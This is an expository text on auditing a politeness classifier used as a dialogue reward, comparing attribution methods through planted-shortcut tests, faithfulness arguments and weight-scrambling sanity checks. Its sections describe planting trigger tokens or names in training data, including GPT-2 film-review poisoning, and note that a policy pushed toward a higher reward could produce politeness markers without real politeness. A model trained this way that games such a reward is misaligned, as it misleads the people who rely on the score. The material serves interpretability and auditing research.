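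The researchers added both patterns to a simpler classifier that used hand-written linguistic features. They also removed five older features for first- and second-person pronouns, which had seemed less important in the activations and the maps. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.8% on Wikipedia and from 65.2% to 65.7% on Stack Exchange. About half of the improvement came from removing those five features.

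These gains are small and could easily be due to chance. The Wikipedia test set has 436 requests, so 1.2 points is about five requests, and the two new features account for only two or three of them. The neural classifier reached 85.8% on the same test, so most of its advantage remained unexplained.

The experiment measures whether a pattern helps predict the annotators' ratings. It doesn't show whether the neural classifier uses that pattern, which is the question the maps raise. A feature that counts the word "help" might also improve accuracy on Wikipedia, whatever the reason the word is associated with politeness. Testing on Stack Exchange gives some protection against patterns that hold only on Wikipedia, but the gain there was just half a point.

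### Three replies from Polite-RL

Niu and Bansal mapped three replies: an apology that contains "sorry" twice, "yes sir i will take care of it", and a reply that calls the listener "a smart looking guy". The maps highlight both uses of "sorry", and also "sir" and "smart". Niu and Bansal interpret these words as apology, polite address and deference, and conclude that the classifier "has learned to identify multiple politeness strategies".

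The paper's best evidence that the reward is useful comes from human ratings. Six systems each replied to 300 film conversations. Two annotators, who could see the conversation, rated every reply for politeness and dialogue quality on five-point scales. The classifier also scored the replies.

| System | Source of its replies | Human politeness | Human quality | Mean classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
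| Base model | Ordinary dialogue training | 3.11 | 3.42 | 0.49 |
| Polite-RL | Training with the classifier's reward | 3.50 | 3.54 | 0.61 |
| Label fine-tuning | Training with a label for the desired politeness | 3.63 | 3.39 | 0.72 |
| Fusion | Base model mixed with a model of polite film lines | 3.23 | 3.05 | 0.61 |
| Retrieval | Film lines the classifier scored as polite | 3.57 | 3.15 | 0.88 |
| Generic-10 | Ten common polite sentences from the corpus | 3.66 | 2.99 | 0.93 |

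Human raters found Polite-RL significantly more polite than the base model. Its quality score was also slightly higher, but not statistically significantly so. The politeness ratings would hardly have improved if the classifier had rewarded only words unrelated to politeness, so the policy learned something that people recognize as polite, without obviously making the conversation worse.

Across the six systems, human politeness ratings and classifier scores have a correlation of 0.827, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is encouraging, but it is based on only six averages, so the classifier could misjudge many individual replies and still rank the systems roughly correctly. It gave Polite-RL and Fusion the same mean score of 0.61, although people rated Polite-RL 0.27 points higher. The Retrieval system's high classifier score was guaranteed because it could choose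 only from lines the classifier had already scored above 0.8. But people also rated those lines as polite, which is evidence in the classifier's favour.

These results don't distinguish politeness from its surface markers. Replies with "thank you" or "sorry" are usually polite, so a classifier that only counted such words would also agree with people on average. Training raised the policy's mean reward only from 0.49 to 0.61, and pushing it much higher might produce replies that contain the markers without being polite.

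One of the sample replies shows a mild version of this. A line in the conversation describes a man's lips twisting into a smile, and Polite-RL responds "your lips are so beautiful". Niu and Bansal point out that the compliment goes to the wrong person. The classifier's only input is the reply, so it can reward a compliment that makes no sense in the conversation.

### Errors outside the forums

Another reason for caution is that the classifier was less accurate on a forum it wasn't trained on. The version that supplied the reward was trained on all the labelled requests from both sites, so none were left to test it on. The closest available estimate of its accuracy on film lines is the 70.2% that the Wikipedia-trained version reached on Stack Exchange, which may be too high.

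Among the 13 film lines that Niu and Bansal drew at random, some high scores seem to come from a short phrase in an otherwise neutral line. One line that scored 0.97 begins "nah. i have curfew", continues with a stage direction, and ends with "by the way. congratulations". Both "by the way" and praise are associated with politeness in the corpus, and max-pooling may have let them dominate the score.

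The classifier may also have learned patterns from forum requests and applied them too broadly, which would explain some of the low scores. The line about the flask scored 0.03 and contains a direct question. Direct questions have a mean politeness of −0.27 in the corpus. The line about the car accident scored 0.10, perhaps because "accident" is a negative word, and negative words go with slightly lower politeness. These explanations are guesses, since Niu and Bansal published no maps for the 13 lines. Maps of the errors would have been more informative than maps of three replies whose bright words already look right.

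### How "sir" fits two explanations

The highlighted "sir" could mean that the classifier has learned to recognize respectful address, or that it rewards the word wherever it appears. Two invented classifiers show why the map can't settle this. Let $s$ be 1 if a reply contains "sir" and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h$ be 1 if the reply is hostile and 0 if it isn't. To take derivatives, we let both vary continuously between 0 and 1. The log-odds of "polite" are

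$$d_{context} = 2s(1-h) - 3h, \qquad d_{shortcut} = 2s$$

The context classifier rewards "sir" only in a reply that isn't hostile, while the shortcut classifier always rewards it. For "yes sir i will take care of it", $s = 1$ and $h = 0$, and both classifiers give log-odds of 2 and a reward of 0.88. Their derivatives with respect to $s$ are also both 2, so their maps would be equally bright at "sir".

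For "get out of my sight, sir", $s = 1$ and $h = 1$. The context classifier's reward falls to 0.05, but the shortcut classifier still gives 0.88. The classifiers differ in how they treat hostile words, and the polite first reply has none to highlight. Adding a sign to the map wouldn't help, because "sir" raises that reply's score under both classifiers.

The corpus ratings don't settle the question either, because we have no published score for how polite requests with "sir" are in the training data. The 2013 politeness strategies didn't cover honorifics, so *Studying Politeness across Cultures using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (Li, Hickman and colleagues, 2020) added ones such as "Mr." and "Prof." to its feature list. The classifier's embeddings also started from vectors trained on Google News, so it may respond to "sir" partly because the word's vector resembles those of other respectful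 words.

In the sample replies, "sir" also appears after an insult. When one character asks another "are you a total lying, scumsucking pig", the label-fine-tuned model replies "i do n't think so, sir". Niu and Bansal count this as staying polite under abuse, although the reply could easily be contemptuous.

Niu and Bansal didn't test how the score would change if "sir" were removed or moved into an insult. They also didn't make heatmaps for a second classifier for comparison. A classifier that only adds up a weight for each word might highlight "sorry", "sir" and "smart" just as strongly. Niu and Bansal's code is public in the *polite dialogue generation* repository, so other researchers can retrain the classifier and run both checks.

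Newer models also have trouble judging whether a word that often marks politeness does so in a given text. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts reviewed a language model's judgments of whether statements about a text described real signs of politeness. They found the model reliable for "thank you" and "please", but said it too readily accepted "could you", "maybe" and "I think". It also accepted "we" as a sign of solidarity in a text where the word referred to an institution.

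### Plausible and faithful maps

The "sir" map convinces readers because they expect "sir" to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A plausible map of a politeness classifier highlights words that readers associate with politeness, while a faithful map highlights the tokens the classifier relies on, even if they are "scenes" or a question mark.

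Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need one. Niu and Bansal recognize "smart" as deference, which shows that the map is plausible. It may also be faithful, but only an experiment on the classifier can test that.

Plausibility is also hard to measure, because people disagree about which words matter. In a 2021 comparison of BERT and human readers, Hayati and colleagues had three annotators judge each text and highlight the words behind their judgment. For politeness, agreement between at least two annotators was 62.8% on the texts but only 27.4% on the words. "Smart" was among the top words for both people and BERT, which suggests that it is a plausible cue. However, the 500 texts included film reviews and tweets, where "smart" may praise a film rather than show deference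 to a listener.

Training a classifier on words that people have highlighted can make its explanations more plausible. Hayati and colleagues trained StyLEx this way, and across eight styles its word scores had an average correlation of 0.44 with human highlights, compared with 0.039 for integrated gradients on an ordinary BERT classifier. This shows that StyLEx learned to predict what people highlight, but not that its style labels depend on those words.

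To test faithfulness, they trained a new BERT model on only the highest-scoring words from each explanation. For politeness, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 63.1 with StyLEx's words and 43.9 with those from integrated gradients. They take this as a sign that StyLEx's explanations are relatively more faithful. But this result shows only that the words carry information about politeness. The original BERT classifier may have relied on the less informative words, and a faithful map should then highlight those.

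Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and loses information. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. For a politeness reward, saliency maps might be accurate for short apologies but misleading for sarcastic replies that use "sir".

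## Choosing a method by planting a known shortcut

Different attribution methods can produce very different maps of the same classifier. Bastings and colleagues show four maps of a BERT sentiment classifier for one sentence from a film review. The word "eastwood" has the highest score when the map uses the L2 norm of the gradient, but the lowest when it uses gradient times input. If a developer suspected that the classifier links certain actors with good reviews, the first map would support that suspicion and the second would count against it.

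Comparing the maps doesn't show which one is faithful, because nobody knows which tokens an ordinary classifier relies on. Bastings and colleagues got around this by training classifiers on data in which they had planted a *shortcut*, a simple rule that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real task. They then checked whether each method ranked the planted tokens at the top.

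### The protocol

1. Choose the kind of shortcut that the method should be able to expose.
2. Copy some examples from a real dataset, insert invented tokens at random positions, and give each copy the label that the shortcut dictates, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original data. Make a separate test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another, with the same architecture, on the original data.
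4. Confirm that the classifier trained on mixed data gets close to 100% of the synthetic test set right, and that the clean one gets about 50%.
5. Use each attribution method to rank the tokens of every synthetic test text.
6. Measure how close the planted tokens come to the top.

The fourth step establishes which tokens matter. The labels in the synthetic test set don't depend on the original text, so only the planted tokens can help predict them. In the experiments, the clean classifiers got 50% right, while the classifiers trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% right on every synthetic test set, so they must have used the planted tokens.

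The mixed datasets were 20% larger than the originals. Bastings and colleagues chose this figure without tuning it, aiming for an increase large enough for the classifier to learn the shortcut but small enough not to harm its performance on normal text. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points or less, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the shortcut.

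They planted three types of shortcut. The last column of the table gives an invented politeness rule of a similar form.

| Type | Planted rule | Similar rule for politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | One token always means label 0, and another always means label 1 | "Sir" always counts as polite |
| Token in context | The same two tokens fix the label, but only if a third token is also present | "Sir" counts as polite only if "please" is also present |
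| Ordered pair | Two tokens are both present, and the one that comes first fixes the label | "Please" counts as polite after "could" but not before it |

The two-token types resemble shortcuts that classifiers learn from real data. Sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews, for example, learn to rely mostly on ratings such as "3 out of 10". The "3" alone doesn't make a review negative, and word order matters.

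For these two types, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single planted tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels. These decoys make it harder for the classifier to treat every text with a strange token as a special case, and they keep one token alone from revealing the label.

### Precision and mean rank

*Precision at k* is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that are planted ones, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. For N test texts,

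$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\text{number of planted tokens among the top } k \text{ in text } j}{k}$$

*Mean rank* is how far down the ranking we must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. Suppose a method ranks the two planted tokens in a 20-token text 1st and 14th. Its precision at 2 is 0.5 and its rank is 14. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2, while a random ordering would have an expected precision of 2/20, or 0.1.

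The mean rank helps distinguish methods with similar precision. In one test on an LSTM, the L2 norm of the gradient had a precision of 0.56 and the gradient mean had 0.60. But their mean ranks were 13 and 21, so someone using the gradient mean would have to read much further down the list to find the whole shortcut.

### Integrated gradients

Besides derivative saliency and gradient times input, Bastings and colleagues tested two methods that require more computation. *Integrated gradients* starts from a *baseline*, an input that stands for missing information. The baseline might have a zero vector at every position, or the embedding of a mask token or an "unknown word" token. The method moves from the baseline to the real text in small steps and averages the derivatives along the way. If $e$ stands for all the embeddings in the text, $b$ for the baseline and $m$ for the number of steps,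 the value for token $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_i\Big(b + \frac{k}{m}(e-b)\Big)$$

where $g_i(\cdot)$ is the derivative of the score with respect to token $i$'s embedding at that point on the path. With enough steps, the values for all tokens add up to the difference between the score of the real text and the score of the baseline. With one step and a zero baseline, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

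Averaging helps when the score has saturated. Suppose a text has a single token with a one-dimensional embedding $x = 1$, and the probability of "polite" is $1/(1+e^{-5x})$. At $x = 1$ the probability is 0.993, but gradient times input is only 0.033 because the curve is almost flat there. The probability at the zero baseline is 0.5, so integrated gradients gives the token 0.493, the full increase over the baseline.

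### LIME

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) doesn't use derivatives. It makes many copies of the text with random tokens masked, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the scores from which tokens are present. This weighted sum is a *surrogate model*, a simple stand-in for the classifier that only has to be accurate for variations on one text. LIME chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

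$$\sum_j \pi_j\Big(S_j - w_0 - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2$$

Here $S_j$ is the classifier's score for copy $j$, and $v_{ji}$ is 1 if that copy keeps token $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The factor $\pi_j$ gives more influence to copies closer to the original text. The weight $w_i$ is token $i$'s value on the map.

LIME can give credit to a word that gradients miss. In the earlier max-pooling example, "thanks" scored 3, "appreciate" scored 2.8, and the logit was the larger of the two. Gradient times input gives "thanks" 3 and "appreciate" 0. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same result, because "thanks" scores higher at every step along the path. LIME uses four copies of the text, with logits of 3 for both words, 3 for "thanks" alone, 2.8 for "appreciate" alone and 0 for neither. If the copies have equal weight, LIME gives "thanks" 1.6 and "appreciate" 1.4, because either word can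 nearly replace the other.

### Results for an LSTM and for BERT

Bastings and colleagues planted each type of shortcut in three datasets. SST-2 has single sentences from film reviews, which average about 20 tokens. IMDB has full reviews, about ten times as long. The third has Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. The table shows the range of precision across the datasets. Integrated gradients uses logits, 100 steps, and a baseline of "unknown word" tokens for the LSTM and mask tokens for BERT. LIME uses 3,000 copies and replaces masked words with the "unknown word" token.

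| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, single token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

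The L2 norm, one of the simplest methods, worked best for BERT. Its lowest precision, 0.87, was for a token in context in the long IMDB reviews. For the LSTM, the same method had a precision of only about 0.5 on every two-token shortcut, which is what a method would score if it always found one planted token and missed the other. Its mean ranks were between 11 and 50, so it often put at least one of the tokens far down the list.

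Gradient times input had nearly the opposite pattern. It ranked the single planted token first in essentially every text for the LSTM, but did poorly on BERT. Even for the LSTM, it did worse on harder shortcuts, and its precision fell to 0.35 for a token in context in IMDB.

Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking their norm made the results for BERT much worse. Precision was between 0.34 and 0.46 across all datasets and shortcut types, whether the researchers differentiated the logit or the probability. Bastings and colleagues blame averaging for a poor result in a concurrent study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

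Results also depend on the settings of the methods that need more computation. Increasing integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 steps usually made little difference, but the baseline mattered. With a zero baseline on BERT, its precision was the same as that of gradient times input, so the extra computation didn't help. Using the mask token as the baseline raised precision for single tokens in SST-2 from 0.29 to 0.71, but differentiating the probability instead of the logit lowered it to 0.48. For single tokens in the toxicity data, increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 raised LIME's precision on BERT from 0.67 to 0.98.

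Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients work better on BERT partly because of its residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and may make the gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The gap between the LSTM and BERT on two-token shortcuts is less likely to be chance, because it appears in all three datasets.

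### What this means for the politeness heatmaps

The Polite-RL classifier is closer to Bastings and colleagues' LSTM than to BERT. Both LSTM classifiers start from pretrained 300-dimensional word vectors and process them with a two-way LSTM. Bastings and colleagues' classifier then takes an attention-weighted average over positions, while Polite-RL uses convolution filters and max-pooling, a design they didn't test. Max-pooling could make derivative saliency worse, because it hides phrases that score just below the maximum, or better, because fewer positions pass on a derivative. The precision of about 0.5 is therefore a reason to doubt the Polite-RL heatmaps, but not an estimate of their accuracy.

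The doubt is weaker for the conclusion that a token is rewarded than for the conclusion that it earns the reward on its own. Film replies are short, like the sentences in SST-2, where the L2 norm ranked a single planted token first 95% of the time. If the politeness classifier rewards "sir" wherever it appears, a derivative map of a short reply would probably show it. But "sir" could also be half of a two-token rule, and a map that highlighted only that half would look the same.

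Faintness on a derivative map is also weak evidence that a word is unimportant, because the label can depend on a faint word. Aubakirova and Bansal treated some words as less important partly because they were faint. However, their classifier had convolutions and no LSTM, so the planted-shortcut results are less directly relevant to it.

These results favour gradient times input for mapping an LSTM politeness classifier if the suspected shortcut is a single word, and integrated gradients or LIME if it could be a phrase. LIME can also detect interchangeable polite phrases that max-pooling hides from gradients.

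### Newer language models

The L2 norm's success on BERT may not carry over to decoder models, which process text from left to right and include most current language models. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 that compare attribution methods on decoders disagree about which is best.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) come closest to the planted-shortcut protocol in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2, a small decoder, to classify film reviews after planting one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative ones. With planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%. At 1%, the classifier got every review wrong when it contained the name associated with the opposite sentiment.

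Eshuijs and colleagues then measured how well each method's scores separated the planted names from random names. LIME and their own method both did better than integrated gradients. Their method finds the attention heads that push the model towards a label and traces those heads' output back to the tokens. The study didn't include plain gradients or gradient times input, so we can't tell from it whether the L2 norm would do as well on a decoder as on BERT.

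Nguyen and colleagues found that integrated gradients worked better than plain gradients for steering Llama-3.1-8B. They used each method to pick influential tokens, then used those tokens to decide how to adjust the model's internal activations. Average accuracy on three tests (truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to context) was 59.8% with integrated gradients, 55.4% with plain gradients and 52.8% with random tokens. This is good evidence that integrated gradients is useful for steering a model, but it doesn't directly show that the method finds the tokens behind a particular score.

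Other studies mask or remove the highest-ranked tokens and measure how the output changes. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that integrated gradients beat gradient times input in three such comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with combined scores of 14.6 against 8.7, 61.6 against 29.2, and 11.1 against 1.7. But Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that derivative saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients had average scores within 0.01 of each other on the same model and on Mistral-7B. They masked tokens at random, with probabilities based on the attribution scores, kept the same expected number of words for every method, and measured how well those words preserved the output. All three methods beat random scores on average, but most methods had an advantage only when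 more than half of the words remained.

In some settings, gradients do worse than chance. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept only the top 20% of tokens chosen by each method and checked how well the model's prediction survived, compared with keeping 50 random sets of the same size. They tested seven decoders on four English datasets with two methods, gradients and attention weights. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the method's tokens lost to random ones more than half the time. Most of the 18 used gradients, which often picked function words at the start of the sentence. For Llama-3.2, gradients beat random tokens 42% of the time on SST-2 sentences but 69% of the time on full IMDB reviews. Gradient maps of politeness may therefore be unreliable, because most requests and replies are short.

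Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) also found gradients weak in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They tested how well several methods identified the parts of a document or a chain of reasoning that had influenced a model's answer. The L1 norm of the gradient consistently did worse than a weighted combination of attention heads whose weights were learned from the effects of removing tokens. That combination performed about as well as surrogate models like LIME's, with much less computation per text.

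Part of the disagreement comes from the different tests. In Basu and Chakraborty's test of BERT on SST-2, LIME's top tokens preserved the prediction much better than those from gradients, with scores of 0.62 and 0.39. But in the planted-shortcut test, the L2 norm did slightly better than LIME on the same kind of model and text. Removing tokens also creates unnatural text, and the method of removal can change the result. For one combination of model and dataset, attention weights beat random tokens 86% of the time when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the remaining words, but only 43% of the time when they replaced those words with words from other texts.

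Agreement between attribution methods doesn't show that they are right. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ranked internal features of GPT-2 by their importance to a sentiment classifier. The rankings from three attribution methods correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but only at 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured effects of changing the features. Three similar maps of a politeness reward could therefore all be wrong in the same way. It is safer to plant a known shortcut in the kind of classifier that will supply the reward and check which methods find it.

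### A test for a politeness reward

The politeness corpus has 5,480 labelled requests, which is enough for this test. We could hold back 480 of them, half polite and half impolite, and use the other 5,000 for training. For each type of shortcut, we would follow the 20% rule by adding 1,000 altered copies to the training set, then train a separate classifier on the result. The planted tokens could be "qpol", "qrud" and "qctx". Each must have its own entry in the classifier's vocabulary, because a classifier that takes whole words as input would otherwise treat them all as the same unknown word.

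| Shortcut | Tokens in each added copy | Label | Precision that disqualifies a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | "qpol" or "qrud" | Polite with "qpol", impolite with "qrud" | Below 0.9 |
| Token in context | "qctx" and either "qpol" or "qrud" | Polite with "qpol", impolite with "qrud" | Below 0.75 |
| Ordered pair | "qpol" and "qrud" | Polite if "qpol" comes first, otherwise impolite | Below 0.75 |

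The cut-offs are a matter of judgment. A method that finds only one of two planted tokens in every request has a precision of 0.5. To reach the 0.75 cut-off, a method must find both in at least half of the requests.

For the two-token shortcuts, we would also insert only one of the two planted tokens into about 1,000 of the original training requests, split evenly between the two labels. In every dataset, we would add a neutral token, "qneu", to equal numbers of polite and impolite requests. If a method ranks "qneu" as high as "qpol", it may be highlighting rare tokens in general rather than those that affect the score. Eshuijs and colleagues' comparison with random names serves a similar purpose.

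For the synthetic test set, we make two copies of each of the 480 held-back requests, one with each label, giving 960 in total. The classifier trained on mixed data should get at least 99% of these right, and a clean one about half. If the first classifier falls short, it may be relying on something else, and we can't use the test to judge the attribution methods until we add more copies and retrain. Both classifiers should also have similar accuracy on the unaltered requests. With 480 requests and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

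We then rank the tokens in all 960 texts. For signed methods, the token that pushes most strongly towards the predicted label should come first, so we reverse the signs when the classifier predicts "impolite". Training each classifier three times with different random seeds would show whether a method passed by luck.

In Bastings and colleagues' results for SST-2, gradient times input and LIME would meet these cut-offs for the LSTM, and the L2 norm and LIME would meet them for BERT. The L2 norm would fail for the LSTM because its precision on two-token shortcuts was about 0.5.

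A method that passes should then face a harder test, because invented tokens that always determine the label are easier to find than most real shortcuts. We could plant an ordinary word that doesn't occur in the corpus, put it in only 1% of the training requests, and give it the "wrong" label one time in ten. Weak shortcuts can still matter. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted names in 0.1% of reviews and matched them with the expected label only 80% of the time, names that pointed to the wrong label still reduced accuracy by four percentage points. But 1% of 5,000 is only 50 requests, which may be too few for a small LSTM to learn the shortcut. Before ranking tokens, we should check that swapping the planted word for a neutral one changes the score.

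Planting tokens also doesn't test whether a method can detect a missing word. Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences and tested whether attribution could identify the internal features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.79 when they added a sentiment clause but only 0.52 when they deleted a sentiment word. If a classifier lowers the reward of requests that lack "please", the missing word has no position on the map, so even a method that passes every test above may not reveal the rule.

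## How a convincing map can mislead

A developer who plants "qpol" in the training data knows which token a good map should highlight, but someone auditing a real politeness reward doesn't know which word, if any, the classifier might be misusing. The auditor can only judge whether the maps look reasonable. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with image classifiers in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

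### Shortcuts that the maps miss

The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They added an artefact (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. On the hand X-rays, for example, a hospital's tag marked children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network had learned to rely on the artefact, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and required more than 85% of them to switch to the artefact's class. For a normal network, fewer than 10% could switch with any of the artefacts.

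They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps and the text tag.

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying network on tagged images, and an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Relying and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
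| Relying and normal networks, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The second row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. If the two networks' maps are similar, the auditor can't tell from them that anything is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested could conclusively reveal an unknown artefact. But by their rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the two networks' maps did differ. The auditor would need a normal network for comparison to use that difference.

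Their experiment with people is better evidence. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on an artefact, the median rating was 4 when participants saw only its predictions and 3 when they saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Telling participants that there might be an artefact didn't change either median. The maps raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier.

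Part of the difficulty is that a map can colour only what is in the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that had learned to recognize sheep by a planted patch. A standard map of a misclassified image did not show the patch, because the image didn't contain it.

Rare words cause the same problem in text. In the film-review experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, planting actors' names in 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to mislead the classifier. At that rate, someone who maps 100 random texts has a 74% chance of seeing none that contain the shortcut, since $0.997^{100} \approx 0.74$. Mapping about 1,000 texts gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

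Two studies from August 2026 offer other ways to search for shortcuts. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much of a classifier's prediction comes from an image, a text and their interaction, and flags inputs whose profile is unusual for a reference population. In tests with planted shortcuts, the method flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of text shortcuts, with no false alarms on the clean inputs. For a politeness reward, we could flag replies in which one token has an unusually large share of the attribution. This would still require replies that contain the shortcut, and it would fail if most of the reference replies contained it too.

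*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for surface patterns without using saliency maps. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests then keep the patterns that correlate with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The classifier may not use every such pattern, so the researchers also edit the patterns out of texts and measure how its predictions change. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data. They also ran the search on preference data for reward models. A similar search could give an auditor of a politeness reward a list of patterns to test, though it can find only those the language model proposes.

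### Highlighting a word the classifier ignores

A map can also suggest that a network relies on a feature it ignores. In the last row of the table, the normal networks ignored the tag, but their maps had similarities of 0.42 to 0.76 with the ideal map of a network that relies on it. For the dog photographs, the normal network's maps matched the ideal map better (0.76) than those of the network that used the tag (0.71). An auditor who suspected the tag and saw it highlighted would have concluded that both networks relied on it.

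Derivative saliency measures how the score responds to tiny changes in a word's embedding, not to replacing the word with another. So "sir" could also be bright even if replacing it with "there" would hardly change the score.

The planted-token test for the politeness classifier can measure this error with little extra work, because it already includes a clean classifier. We give that classifier an untrained embedding for "qpol", map the same synthetic requests, and count how often "qpol" ranks first. In a request with 20 tokens, a random ranking would put it first 5% of the time. If it ranks first much more often than that, the method ranks the token highly whether or not the classifier has learned anything about it, so a high rank for "qpol" is poor evidence of a shortcut.

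### Can a second classifier read the maps?

In a reply to the 2022 study, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that maps contain information about shortcuts that people can't see. They replaced the human auditor with a detector, a classifier that predicts from a map whether the network behind it relies on an artefact. For each of three artefacts (a square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the detector on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30. Its accuracy is the *explainer divergence score*, where 0.5 is chance.

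With integrated gradients, the score was between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of simple images and between 0.99 and 1.00 on another. On the hardest images, which didn't contain the artefact and came from classes that it didn't mark, the detector was right 59% to 69% of the time in the first set and at least 98% of the time in the second. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such maps that a person could have used.

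They also criticize the similarity measure. In a test with invented maps, they compared networks that rely on the artefact with normal networks, using images without the artefact. The similarity was 0.996 for pure noise and 0.991 for ideal maps. Because the measure barely separates a useless method from an ideal one, its results are weak evidence, which is another reason to rely more on the experiment with people.

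The reply shows that a shortcut can leave traces in maps of inputs that don't contain it. But its detector can't help an auditor find an unknown shortcut, because the detector needs 70 networks deliberately trained to use that shortcut. We would already have to suspect "sir" to build a detector for it, and then it would be easier to change the word in some replies and see what happens to the score. The experiments also used very simple images, so we don't know how strong such traces would be in text.

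### Scrambling the classifier's weights

A saliency map can look convincing without showing anything the model has learned. A method that always favoured emotional words would highlight "sorry" and "idiot" for any classifier, even one that had learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the input rather than what the network has learned.

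For the Polite-RL classifier, the check could go as follows:

1. Compute maps of about 200 replies with the trained classifier.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random values, drawn as they would be at the start of training, and compute the maps again.
3. Do the same for the convolution filters, then the LSTM and finally the embeddings, leaving the earlier replacements in place.
4. After each step, compute the rank correlation between the original and new token values in each reply, and count how often the top token is the same.
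5. Repeat with several random seeds and average the results.

If the maps depend on what the classifier has learned, the rank correlation should fall to about zero, and agreement on the top token should fall to about chance, which is 10% for a ten-token reply.

The embeddings come last because they can preserve part of a map by themselves. Some pretrained vectors may be longer than others for reasons unrelated to politeness. If the vector for "sorry" is three times as long as the one for "the", and both tokens get random gradients of equal size, the absolute value of gradient times input will be about three times as large for "sorry" on average. An unsigned map could then keep highlighting "sorry" even when every layer above the embeddings is random.

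Another check would be to randomly shuffle the labels "polite" and "impolite" among the training requests, train a new classifier until it has memorized the shuffled labels, and compare its maps with the original classifier's maps. If they match, the maps don't depend on how the words relate to politeness.

In the 2018 experiments on images, plain gradients changed in both checks, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers were scrambled, because multiplying by the pixel values partly reproduces the picture. But the rank correlation between the signed values of the original and new maps fell to zero almost immediately.

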